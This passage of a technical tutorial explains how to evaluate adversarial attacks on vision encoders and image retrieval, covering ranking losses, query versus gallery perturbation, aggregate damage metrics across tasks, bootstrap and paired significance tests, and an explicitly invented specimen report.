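"Recall at K" can mean either the share of the relevant images that appear in the top K or the share of queries with at least one relevant image in the top K.

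| Metric | Before | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 95.0% | 28.8% |
| Precision at 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Recall at 1, share of relevant images | 25% | 0% |
| Recall at 1, any relevant image | 100% | 0% |
| Recall at 5, either meaning | 100% | 0% |

Recall at K and precision at K can fall to zero, but AP can't. If the four relevant images in a gallery of ten are ranked last, AP is still 28.2%. The minimum is much lower in a large gallery.

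### When the two attacks are the same

Belousov and colleagues attack retrieval with a task-agnostic loss, the cosine between clean and attacked features. If an evaluator uses this attack as the task-specific reference, the task-agnostic attack is compared with itself, so its relative efficiency is 100%.

The feature attack suits retrieval well because it can reverse the ranking without any knowledge of the gallery. If it drives the cosine between the clean and attacked queries to −1, the two point in opposite directions, so the query's similarity to every gallery image changes sign.

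The two attacks coincide only if the attacker targets the same features that the index stores. In an ablation on the small DINOv2 at 40 dB, Pulfer and colleagues reduced the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens to −0.8 by attacking the class token, but only to −0.3 by attacking the patch tokens. Attacking the class token would therefore probably do more damage to an index of class tokens. Some systems also add a stage after the encoder, such as one that matches local details between the query and the 100 top-ranked images. This stage is a kind of head, so the task-specific attack should account for it.

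When the attack can't reach −1, the direction the features move matters as well as the distance. Suppose the query's features lie at an angle of 0°, a relevant image at 10° and an irrelevant one at −30°. Moving the query to 40° leaves the relevant image closer (30° away, against 70°). A smaller move, to −15°, puts the irrelevant image first (15° away, against 25°). An attacker who knows the gallery can choose the more damaging direction. For retrieval, the useful comparison is therefore between attackers who know the gallery and those who don't.

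### Ranking losses

An attacker who knows the gallery needs a loss that depends on the ranking. Ranks are whole numbers that change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, replace them with inequalities between distances. To push a set of relevant images C down the ranking, the attacker alters the query q to solve

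minimise Σ_c Σ_x max(0, d(q, x) − d(q, c))

where c runs over C, x runs over the gallery, and d is the distance between feature vectors scaled to length 1. (Ranking by this distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine.) If a relevant image is at distance 0.4 and an irrelevant one at 0.9, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss. Once the attack has moved them to 0.8 and 0.7, the pair adds nothing, and the attack concentrates on pairs that are still in the right order. Swapping the two distances gives a loss that pushes chosen images up.

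This loss gives every pair the same weight, whereas AP depends mostly on the top of the list. With a single relevant image, a fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers AP by 50 points, while a fall from rank 100 to rank 1,000 lowers it by 0.9. The evaluator should therefore select the final image by AP rather than by the loss.

Some attackers want to promote one chosen image, which a plain feature attack can't do, without making the other results look odd. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), the conference version of the same work, warns that an altered query for a lamp may return shelves or toasters, and adds a term that keeps the most relevant results near the top. This makes the attack much harder. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues moved a randomly chosen image from the middle of the ranking to the top 3.7% without the term, but only to the top 29.2% with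 it.

Tolias, Radenović and Chum proposed a targeted feature attack in 2019, called the targeted mismatch attack, which raises the cosine similarity between the features of the altered query and those of a target image the attacker chooses. The optimisation uses only the encoder, so the attack is task-agnostic by the definition used here, although the attacker may use knowledge of the gallery to pick the target.

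### Is a ranking loss stronger than a feature attack?

Zhou and colleagues ran a plain feature attack and two attacks that use the gallery's class labels against the same models. The "misrank" attack is meant to bring even the farthest image of a wrong class closer to the query than the nearest image of the right class. The "top-1" attack moves the query towards the nearest image of a wrong class. The table gives recall at 1 as a percentage. The budget is 77/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and 8/255 on Stanford Online Products. EST and ACT are forms of adversarial training.

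| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Feature attack | Misrank | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.0 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 10.5 |
| MNIST | EST | 98.3 | 78.4 | 58.6 | 31.6 |
| MNIST | ACT | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 87.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EST | 78.6 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ACT | 79.4 | 58.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Products | None | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
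| Products | EST | 46.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 |
| Products | ACT | 47.5 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 27.8 |

On the undefended models, the feature attack does at least as much damage as either of the others, but on the EST models it is never the strongest. Its efficiency there relative to the top-1 attack is 30% on MNIST and 35% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are low partly because EST, like DeACL, trains the model on images whose features have moved as far as possible, which defends against this same attack. On the ACT models, which were trained against a different attack, the feature attack is again the strongest, though only narrowly on Products.

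An ideal attack with access to the gallery would do at least as much damage as a feature attack, so the misrank and top-1 attacks must have fallen well short of the optimum in several rows. This is possibly because each of them follows only one or two gallery images at a time, while Zhou and colleagues' sum over pairs uses many more. A ranking loss therefore doesn't guarantee a strong reference. The evaluator should strengthen the pairwise attack as described earlier, with the feature attack's image as an extra starting point and candidate, and keep the image that gives the lowest AP.

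When the attacker alters only queries, choosing the most damaging image for each query gives the lowest mAP, because mAP is an average over queries. This avoids the search that mIoU requires. It also adds little computation, since comparing a query with 5,000 stored vectors of 384 numbers takes about 2 million multiplications, less than a thousandth of the number in a pass through the small DINOv2.

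### Results on Revisited Oxford

Pulfer and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2 on Revisited Oxford, a benchmark of Oxford buildings introduced in *Revisiting Oxford and Paris* (Radenović, Iscen and colleagues, 2018). It has 70 queries and a gallery of 4,993 images. Annotators marked a gallery image as easy if it clearly shows the building from the same side as the query, and as hard if the building is recognisable but difficult to match. The easy setting counts only easy images as relevant, the hard setting counts only hard ones, and the medium setting counts both. Each setting removes the images it ignores before computing AP. The easy setting ignores hard images, so an attack that replaces easy views with hard views of the same building does not lower AP in that setting.

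The table shows mAP in per cent at 40 dB. The last two rows are estimates, explained below.

| Encoder | Easy, clean | Easy, attacked | Medium, clean | Medium, attacked | Hard, clean | Hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.1 | 0.6 | 67.3 | 1.1 | 41.4 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B | 85.7 | 1.6 | 71.7 | 2.0 | 49.4 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L | 87.9 | 1.0 | 74.4 | 1.9 | 53.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 | 7.4 | 72.9 | 7.5 | 52.3 | 4.2 |
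| Random ranking | – | 0.9 | – | 1.5 | – | 0.7 |
| Lowest possible | – | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |

If a gallery of N images contains R relevant ones, the expected AP of a random ranking is

(1/N) · [H + (R − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

and the lowest possible AP is roughly (R + 1)/(2N). Radenović and colleagues' label counts work out at about 38 easy, 26 hard and 4,906 negative images per building view. The estimates are rough because the benchmark averages over queries, and some views have more queries than others.

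For ViT-S, the attacked scores are below those of a random ranking in all three settings. The attack has pushed the relevant images towards the bottom, as a partial reversal would, rather than only removing the information about the building. The medium score is probably higher than the other two only because more images count as relevant in that setting. ViT-G, which has over a billion parameters, still scores well above random. Pulfer and colleagues attribute this to greater robustness, but their 50 steps may also have been too few for the larger model. A run with more steps would help to decide.

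The experiment has no ranking-loss reference, so it can't show how much an attacker would gain by knowing the gallery, but it can put an upper bound on that gain. No attack can push the easy score below about 0.4%, so the feature attack on ViT-G has a relative efficiency of at least (85.2 − 7.4)/(85.2 − 0.4), or 92%. This minimum is about 91% for ViT-G in the medium setting and above 99% for ViT-S in the easy setting, so knowing the gallery can add very little at 40 dB.

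Belousov and colleagues' results are even closer to the lowest possible score. In the easy setting, PGD at 3/255 left ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L each with an mAP of 0.46%. The scores of three encoders of different sizes would be unlikely to match to two decimals unless nearly all relevant images were at the bottom of the ranking. Converting clean images to dithered greyscale, which reduced classification accuracy to about chance, left an mAP of 0.74%. An evaluator would need a much smaller budget to compare a feature attack with a ranking loss on these encoders.

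### Altering the query or the gallery

Zhou and colleagues describe two attacks on product search. A seller can alter a photograph of their own product so that it ranks higher, and someone who intercepts a customer's query can alter the query. Even with the same perturbation limit per image, the two attacks can differ in total distortion and in effect.

We can illustrate this with the ten-image gallery, assuming that all the clean similarities are positive and that the attack reverses the features of every image it alters.

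| Images altered | Number altered | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.0% |
| The top-ranked relevant image | 1 | 78.8% |
| The query | 1 | 28.8% |
| The four relevant images | 4 | 28.2% |
| The whole gallery | 10 | 28.8% |
| The query and the whole gallery | 11 | 95.0% |

Altering the whole gallery uses ten times as much total distortion as altering the query and produces the same ranking. Altering only the four relevant images does slightly more damage than altering all ten, because the irrelevant images stay above them. If the evaluator attacks both the query and the gallery, the sign changes cancel and the ranking returns to normal. Real attacks rarely reverse the features completely, so the ranking would recover only partly. Even so, a script that perturbs every image in a dataset could make a vulnerable encoder look robust.

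Altering a query affects only that query's results, while altering a gallery image can change the results of every later search. Promoting one image for several queries is harder than promoting it for one. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues moved a gallery image from the middle of the ranking to the top 3.3% for one query, but only to the top 15.9% on average for ten queries.

On Revisited Oxford, an attack on the queries alters 70 images and an attack on the whole gallery alters 4,993. Pulfer and colleagues don't state which they did, and either attack could produce a near-zero mAP. Researchers should report which images they altered, how many, and the budget per image. For query attacks on this benchmark, the evaluator should measure distortion on the cropped region used as the query, not on the full photograph. For gallery attacks, the evaluator must recompute the stored features and can't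 pick the best attack for each image separately, because each altered image affects many queries.

### Retrieval between images and text

Models such as CLIP can retrieve the caption for an image or the image for a caption. A perturbed image is the query in the first case and part of the gallery in the second, so evaluating both with the same attacked images tests two different threats.

Papers on these attacks often report a failure rate at K, the share of queries with no correct match in the top K results. Suppose each of 1,000 images has one correct caption in a set of 1,000 captions, and every image that fails before the attack also fails after it.

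| | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before the attack | 300 | 120 | 60 |
| Failures after the attack | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Failure rate, all images | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Failure rate, images that first succeeded | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| Failure rate of a random ranking | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

As in classification, counting all the images attributes the system's own mistakes to the attack, and here those mistakes make up 30% at K = 1. The set of images that succeeded before the attack also changes with K, so the evaluator should report its size at each K.

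Failure at K = 10 is harder to cause than failure at K = 1, and it can separate attacks that have similar failure rates at K = 1. In Silva and colleagues' caption search on Flickr30K, the failure rate for their attention attack was 9 points lower than for their feature attack at K = 1 and 23 points lower at K = 10. Failure rates above 99% leave little room for such differences, since a random ranking of 1,000 captions fails that often.

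## Combining the tasks and reporting the result

An evaluator who has measured accuracy, mIoU and mAP under several attacks often wants one number for each attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists separate measures of damage for classifiers, object detectors and segmenters. To combine such measures, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give a point of each metric.

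### Is a 40-point loss the same on every task?

A 40-point loss of accuracy means the system gets 400 more images wrong in every 1,000. A 40-point loss of mAP can be much milder. If each query has one relevant image, and that image slips from first place to second on 80% of queries, mAP falls from 100% to 60%, although every search still returns the right image in the top two. A 40-point loss of mIoU could mean the system misses 40% of every object, or that it misses eight classes out of 20 completely and segments the rest perfectly. Adding the three losses treats them as equally bad, but whether they are depends on the application.

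Rescaling can at least correct for different starting points. Let m₀ be the clean score, m the score under attack, f the lowest score an attack could reach and r the score under the reference attack. The usual scales are:

- absolute drop: m₀ − m
- drop relative to clean performance: (m₀ − m)/m₀
- drop relative to the floor: (m₀ − m)/(m₀ − f)
- relative efficiency: (m₀ − m)/(m₀ − r)
- rise in error relative to clean error: (m₀ − m)/(1 − m₀), for scores between 0 and 1
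- budget for a fixed loss: the smallest ε at which the drop reaches a chosen level, such as half the distance to the floor

The table applies the first five to a hypothetical attack that lowers each task's score by exactly 40 points. The clean scores are those Pulfer and colleagues measured for the small DINOv2, and the retrieval score is from the hard setting of Revisited Oxford.

| | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
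|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score, % | 96.3 | 81.4 | 41.4 |
| Score under attack, % | 56.3 | 41.4 | 1.4 |
| Absolute drop, points | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drop relative to clean performance | 42% | 49% | 97% |
| Drop relative to the floor | 42% | 49% | 97% |
| Relative efficiency | 42% | 55% | At least 97% |
| Rise in error relative to clean error | 1,081% | 215% | 68% |

Retrieval looks most damaged on three of these scales and least damaged on the last, which divides the loss by the clean error. Classification has a clean error of only 3.7 points, so its loss looks very large on that scale.

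The drop relative to clean performance is misleading when total failure doesn't score zero, as with PaliGemma's yes-or-no questions, where guessing is expected to score 50%. At 40 dB, the model lost 21% of its clean accuracy on these questions, but 43% of the distance between its clean accuracy and that 50% floor. The drop relative to the floor corrects this, but it doesn't work for depth, where the error can grow without limit. Relative efficiency does work for depth, though a weak reference attack inflates it. The budget for a fixed loss doesn't depend on the metric's units, but the evaluator has to measure a whole robustness curve and choose the level of loss.

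### Average relative change

Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network for several tasks, have long had to combine different metrics. *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (2019) compares a multi-task network with separate networks for each task, using the average relative change:

Δ = (1/T) Σₜ (−1)^lₜ · (Mₜ − Bₜ)/Bₜ

Here T is the number of tasks, Mₜ is the multi-task network's score on task t, Bₜ is the single-task network's score, and lₜ is 1 if lower values are better and 0 otherwise. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a library for training ranking models, uses this measure to summarise performance across tasks, and *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) describes it and the mean rank as the two common choices.

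The formula treats scores and errors differently, because a score can fall by at most 100% while an error can rise by any amount. This hardly matters for the comparisons it was designed for, where the changes are small. In one test in *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks*, training a network on four tasks together made it 5.44% worse on average than separate networks. Attacks cause much larger changes. Kowalczuk and colleagues' feature attack on the small DINOv2 lowered accuracy by 99% and mIoU by 100%, and raised the depth error by 214%. Depth has the lowest relative efficiency, 50%, because the task-specific attack raised its error by 431%. But it supplies more than half of the 138% average, so it appears to be the task that the feature attack damaged most.

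*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) points out two other biases. The average favours methods that focus on tasks where large relative gains are easy and gives extra weight to tasks with several metrics. The paper still uses the measure as its main criterion because it is standard.

*Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the measure to attacks. Its average relative performance (ARP) compares each metric before and after the attack, with the sign chosen so that a higher value means more damage. ARP is averaged over the metrics within each task and then over the tasks, which removes the bias towards tasks with several metrics but not the difference between scores and errors.

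Its effect is clearest on the network most like the systems discussed here, in which segmentation, depth estimation and surface normals (the direction each surface faces) share the whole encoder. At 8/255, an attack on depth alone had an ARP of 133.5%, compared with 108.6% for the attack Zhang and colleagues designed to damage every task. But they report that the depth attack affected the other two tasks, on average, only 0.15 times as much as it affected depth. That ratio and the 133.5% ARP together imply relative changes of about 308% for depth and 46% for the other tasks. Three of the five depth metrics are percentages of pixels, which can't fall by more than 100%, so the two error metrics must have risen by more than 600% on average. The attack that mostly damaged one task therefore had the higher ARP.

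On a second dataset, Tiny-Taskonomy, Zhang and colleagues used each task's loss as its metric, so the segmentation metric no longer had a limit. On the fully shared network, an attack on segmentation alone scored 231%, compared with 196% for their balanced attack. The choice of metric can therefore affect which task dominates the average.

Zhang and colleagues' attack is still a useful candidate for the joint baseline. At each step it moves the image in the direction

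sign(Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the current loss on task i. Zhang and colleagues derive this rule from the average relative rise in the losses. But dividing by the current loss, rather than the clean one, makes each step follow the gradient of Σᵢ log Lᵢ. Once a loss has grown tenfold, its gradient counts for a tenth as much, so the attack shifts its effort to tasks it has damaged less. ARP has no such correction, which may be why the depth attack beat it on that measure. The balanced attack also had a higher ARP than a sum with fixed weights in 49 of 50 tests, even though Zhang and colleagues chose those weights by a grid search.

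Normalising by clean performance can also make a defence look better than it is. Adversarial training reduced the ARP of the attacks from 47–106% to 6–29%. But the adversarially trained networks were 14–17% worse on clean images, and ARP leaves out that loss because it measures each network against its own clean score.

### Relative task vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for tasks where an attack doesn't simply succeed or fail. Their relative task vulnerability is the average, over images, of

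(error under attack − clean error)/(clean error)

where the error might be 1 − IoU for segmentation or the mean squared error for depth. It assumes that doubling a small error is as bad as doubling a large one.

Averaging the relative increase in error over images lets a few images with low clean error dominate. Suppose an attack raises the error from 0.01 to 1 on one image and from 0.5 to 1 on another. The relative increases are 99 and 1, so their average is 50. Averaging the errors first gives a rise from 0.255 to 1, a relative increase of 2.9. In classification, the relative increase is also undefined for any image that the system classifies correctly, because the clean error is zero.

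Scores differ greatly in scale between tasks. Under APGD, segmentation scores were between 0.88 and 0.93, while an edge-detection task reached 377.8. Averaging 377.8 with 0.93 gives 189.4, and the average would still have been 188.9 if the attack had done no damage to segmentation. The highest possible segmentation score depends on the clean error, because an error of 1 − IoU can't exceed 1. A clean error of 0.5 can at most double, which gives a score of 1, while a clean error of 0.1 can lead to a score of 9. A more accurate segmentation model can therefore look more vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare models on the same task, where the difference in scale between tasks doesn't matter.

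### The aggregate can decide the winner

Even with relative efficiency, how the tasks are combined can change which attack ranks higher. The table compares two of Pulfer and colleagues' attacks on the small DINOv2: the task-agnostic attack on the class token and the task-specific attack on the classifier.

| Measure | Class-token attack | Classification attack | More effective |
|---|---|---|---|
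| Relative efficiency on classification | 92% | 100% | Classification |
| Relative efficiency on segmentation | 86% | 85% | Class token |
| Mean of the two tasks | 89% | 92.5% | Classification |
| Worst of the two tasks | 86% | 85% | Class token |
| Mean rank among all five attacks | 4 | 3 | Classification |
| Mean rank between these two attacks | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

The class-token attack beats the classification attack on the worst task by only 0.6 points of mIoU. With a weighted mean, it would beat it only if segmentation had more than about 91% of the weight. On the base DINOv2, the classification attack is more effective on both tasks, so the ranking doesn't reverse. On both encoders, the patch-token attack beats the other two on the mean and on the worst task, so it is the best of the three under either aggregate.

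The last two rows illustrate a problem described in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). A method's mean rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The classification attack ranks first on classification and last on segmentation, for a mean of 3, while the class-token attack ranks fourth on both tasks, for a mean of 4. Without the other three attacks, the two are tied. Ranks also treat leads of 0.6 and 7.9 points as equal.

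An average can hide differences between encoders too. Pulfer and colleagues plot the mean relative efficiency over classification and segmentation for 18 encoders, and conclude that task-agnostic attacks are nearly as effective as task-specific ones. In their supplement, which separates the tasks, they note that task-agnostic attacks do significantly worse on the I-JEPA and MAE encoder families.

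### Matching the aggregate to the question

The evaluator should choose the aggregate before seeing the results, according to what the comparison is for.

| Question | Suitable aggregate |
|---|---|
| What would an attack cost an operator who runs a known mix of tasks? | Mean damage, weighted by how often the operator runs each task and what a failure costs |
| How much damage can an attacker count on without knowing the task? | Lowest relative efficiency over the tasks |
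| How badly could an attack damage any one of the tasks? | Largest drop relative to the floor |
| How often does one image defeat every task? | Share of images on which all the tasks fail |
| How much extra distortion does an attacker need without the head? | Budget ratio for each task, with the geometric mean as a summary |

The separate task scores don't determine the share of images on which all the tasks fail. Suppose two attacks each make classification fail on half the images and segmentation fail on half. If the first attack causes both failures on the same half, both tasks fail on 50% of images. If the second causes classification to fail on one half and segmentation on the other, no image has both failures. To measure this share, the evaluator has to define segmentation failure in advance, for example as losing half the image's clean IoU, and use the same images for all the tasks.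 Pascal VOC allows this for classification and segmentation. An Oxford retrieval score comes from different photographs, so it can't be included.

The geometric mean suits budget ratios because a ratio and its inverse cancel out. If task-agnostic attack A needs four times the budget of task-agnostic attack B on one task and a quarter of B's budget on the other, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1. The arithmetic mean is 2.1, from which a reader would wrongly conclude that A needs more overall.

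If the report includes a joint attack, its objective should match the aggregate used to report the result. An attack that maximises mean damage may do little damage to the most resistant task, so it is a poor baseline for a claim about the least-damaged task.

### Uncertainty and paired tests

Some images are easier to attack than others, so every attack should run on the same test images. This removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, and two attacks have these results:

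| | Right under the task-specific attack | Wrong under the task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the task-agnostic attack | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong under the task-agnostic attack | 25 | 825 |

Accuracy is 15% under the task-agnostic attack and 12.5% under the task-specific one, a difference of 2.5 points. Only the 75 images on which the attacks disagree contribute to this difference. If b = 50 and c = 25 are the two kinds of disagreement and n is the number of images, the standard error is

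√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(75 − 0.6)/1,000 = 0.86 points

The 95% interval is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 0.86, or 0.8 to 4.2 points. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images, the interval would have been −0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero.

McNemar's test uses the same disagreements. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 25 would be about 0.005. The relative efficiency in this example is (95 − 15)/(95 − 12.5), or 97%. Its 95% interval is about 95% to 99%, assuming the model also gets the clean version right for every image it gets right under attack. The task-specific attack is therefore very probably stronger, but the difference is small.

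This formula doesn't work for mIoU, which isn't an average over images. The bootstrap does:

1. For every image and attack, and for the clean images, store the pixel counts (TP, FP and FN) for each class.
2. Draw as many images as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add up the counts for the drawn images and compute the mIoU for the clean images and for every attack. Use the same draw for all of them.
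4. Compute the differences, the relative efficiencies and any aggregate over the tasks from these values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity is its interval.

The evaluator should resample images, not pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. Treating the roughly 270 million pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set as independent would give an interval for pixel accuracy less than a hundredth of a percentage point wide. A class that appears in only three images will be missing from about 5% of the resamples, so the evaluator also needs a rule for missing classes, such as leaving them out of the average.

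For mAP, the evaluator resamples queries and averages their stored AP values. If the AP values of the 70 queries in Revisited Oxford have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval on mAP is about ±7 points. Queries that show the same building aren't independent, so it is better to resample whole buildings, which usually widens the interval. The gallery stays fixed, so the interval covers uncertainty about new queries but not about a new gallery.

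The bootstrap fails when accuracy under attack is 0, because every draw also gives 0 and the interval has no width. The upper 95% limit can instead be estimated as 3/n, which is 0.2% for 1,449 images. This problem affects Pulfer and colleagues' results on the small DINOv2, where accuracy was 0.0% under the classification attack and 0.1% under the patch-token attack. If they tested the classifier on the same 1,449 images as the segmenter, the difference is one or two images. They report no intervals, so it is also unclear whether the class-token attack would keep its 0.6-point lead on segmentation with other images.

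Taking the worst task also biases the result downward. If an attack's true relative efficiency is 90% on two tasks, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the lower estimate will average about 88.9%. When the tasks are close, it helps to report how often each attack wins on the chosen aggregate across the bootstrap draws.

### Random starts, new heads and many comparisons

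A confidence interval from one run accounts only for the choice of test images, but PGD's result also depends on its random start. Pulfer and colleagues report an accuracy of 7.9% in one table and 7.5% in another for what appears to be the same class-token attack on the small DINOv2. The evaluator should run both attacks from the same number of random starts, perhaps five, and report the mean and spread. The bootstrap should resample each image together with all its runs, because five runs on 1,000 images are not 5,000 independent results.

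The result can also vary with the head, because two heads trained on the same data with different random seeds have different weights, and a task-specific attack exploits those weights. Training several heads shows whether the result holds for more than one. The evaluator can reuse the task-agnostic images but has to run the task-specific attack again for each head.

If relative efficiency is 93%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 99% for five heads, the mean is 96% and the standard error is 1 point. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is about 93% to 99%. A general claim about an encoder requires this kind of interval because it describes heads trained in the same way. A developer who has already deployed a head needs an interval for that particular head, which comes from resampling the images.

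*Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) notes that the average relative change doesn't account for variation due to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The paper searches over the most important ones before comparing methods, and for some experiments it also plots how the results depend on them. For attacks, the equivalent is to publish the results of the pilot search over step sizes and losses.

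Five attacks form ten pairs, so three tasks and three budgets give 90 possible tests. If all the attacks were equally strong, about four or five of these tests would still give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of such false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The p-value of 0.005 in the worked example is below the corrected threshold for three tests (0.017) but not for 90 (0.0006). The correction is strict when the tests share images, as they do here, so the evaluator should name one or two main comparisons in advance and present the rest as exploratory.

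The common way to test for a difference across tasks is to apply the Friedman test to the ranks of the methods on each task, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* describes. The test treats each task as one observation, so it needs many tasks. With two attacks and three tasks, the p-value is 0.25 even if the same attack wins on every task.

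### A specimen report

This example describes an imaginary evaluation, and all its numbers are invented. The evaluator attacked a frozen encoder that feeds a classification head, a segmentation head and a retrieval index. The test set had 1,000 photographs with labels for all three tasks. For retrieval, the evaluator used each photograph as a query to search a gallery of 20,000 unaltered images. The evaluator measured distortion after saving the attacked images as 224 × 224 pixel PNG files and reloading them.

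Cells with three values give the results for budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, in that order. The ± figures are 95% intervals from a bootstrap over images. Passes are forward and backward passes through the encoder, per image and budget, excluding those used to score finished images. Each attack that uses a head or the gallery gets the extra starting point described earlier, so its passes cover three runs.

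| Attack | Attacker knows | Passes | Median PSNR, dB | Accuracy, % | mIoU, % | mAP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 95 ± 1 | 80 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 0 | 48.1; 42.1; 36.1 | 95 ± 1; 95 ± 1; 94 ± 1 | 80 ± 1; 80 ± 1; 79 ± 1 | 82 ± 2; 82 ± 2; 81 ± 2 |
| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | Encoder | 201 | 49.0; 43.2; 37.5 | 70 ± 3; 32 ± 3; 5 ± 1 | 58 ± 2; 30 ± 2; 14 ± 1 | 48 ± 2; 19 ± 2; 3 ± 1 |
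| Classification | Encoder, classification head | 603 | 49.1; 43.3; 37.6 | 52 ± 3; 15 ± 2; 1 ± 1 | 66 ± 2; 44 ± 2; 25 ± 2 | 63 ± 2; 38 ± 2; 16 ± 2 |
| Segmentation | Encoder, segmentation head, labels | 603 | 49.0; 43.1; 37.5 | 81 ± 2; 60 ± 3; 34 ± 3 | 43 ± 2; 17 ± 2; 6 ± 1 | 68 ± 2; 49 ± 2; 28 ± 2 |
| Retrieval ranking | Encoder, gallery, relevance labels | 603 | 49.0; 43.2; 37.4 | 74 ± 3; 39 ± 3; 9 ± 2 | 63 ± 2; 37 ± 2; 19 ± 2 | 44 ± 2; 15 ± 2; 2 ± 1 |
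| Joint | Encoder, both heads, gallery, all labels | 603 | 49.0; 43.2; 37.5 | 60 ± 3; 21 ± 3; 2 ± 1 | 50 ± 2; 22 ± 2; 9 ± 1 | 50 ± 2; 21 ± 2; 4 ± 1 |

The ± figures don't account for the pairing, so they can't be used to tell whether two attacks differ. The second table therefore gives the relative efficiency of the task-agnostic attack, with intervals from paired draws. The last column gives that attack's budget ratio at half the clean score.

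| Metric | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% (52–64) | 79% (75–82) | 96% (94–97) | 1.4 |
| mIoU | 59% (54–65) | 79% (75–83) | 89% (86–92) | 1.5 |
| mAP | 89% (84–95) | 94% (91–97) | 99% (97–100) | 1.1 |

The imaginary evaluator could summarise the result like this: "At 2/255, our main budget, an attacker without the heads or the gallery does 79% to 94% as much damage as our strongest task-specific attacks, and needs 1.1 to 1.5 times as much distortion to halve performance. At 4/255, the two kinds of attack have nearly equal effects on accuracy and mAP, mostly because of saturation. One joint image has a relative efficiency of at least 91% on every task at 2/255, so the task-agnostic attack isn't the best way to damage all three."

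### Checks for someone else's table

- Look for the distortion that each attack actually used, not only for the epsilon.
- Find out which parts of the system each attacker knew, and whether any attack used true labels.
- Compare the number of passes, and check whether the researchers reran the baselines or copied their scores from another paper.
- Ignore near-equal scores close to the floor, and look for results at a smaller budget.
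- Recompute relative efficiency from the raw scores, and be wary of values above 100%.
- Rank the attacks by their mean and again by their worst task. If the order changes, ask which ranking fits the paper's claim.
- Convert the smallest important difference in accuracy into a number of images. A difference of 0.1 points on 1,000 images is a single image.
- Count the attacks, tasks and budgets that the researchers tried, and check whether they chose the headline comparison in advance.
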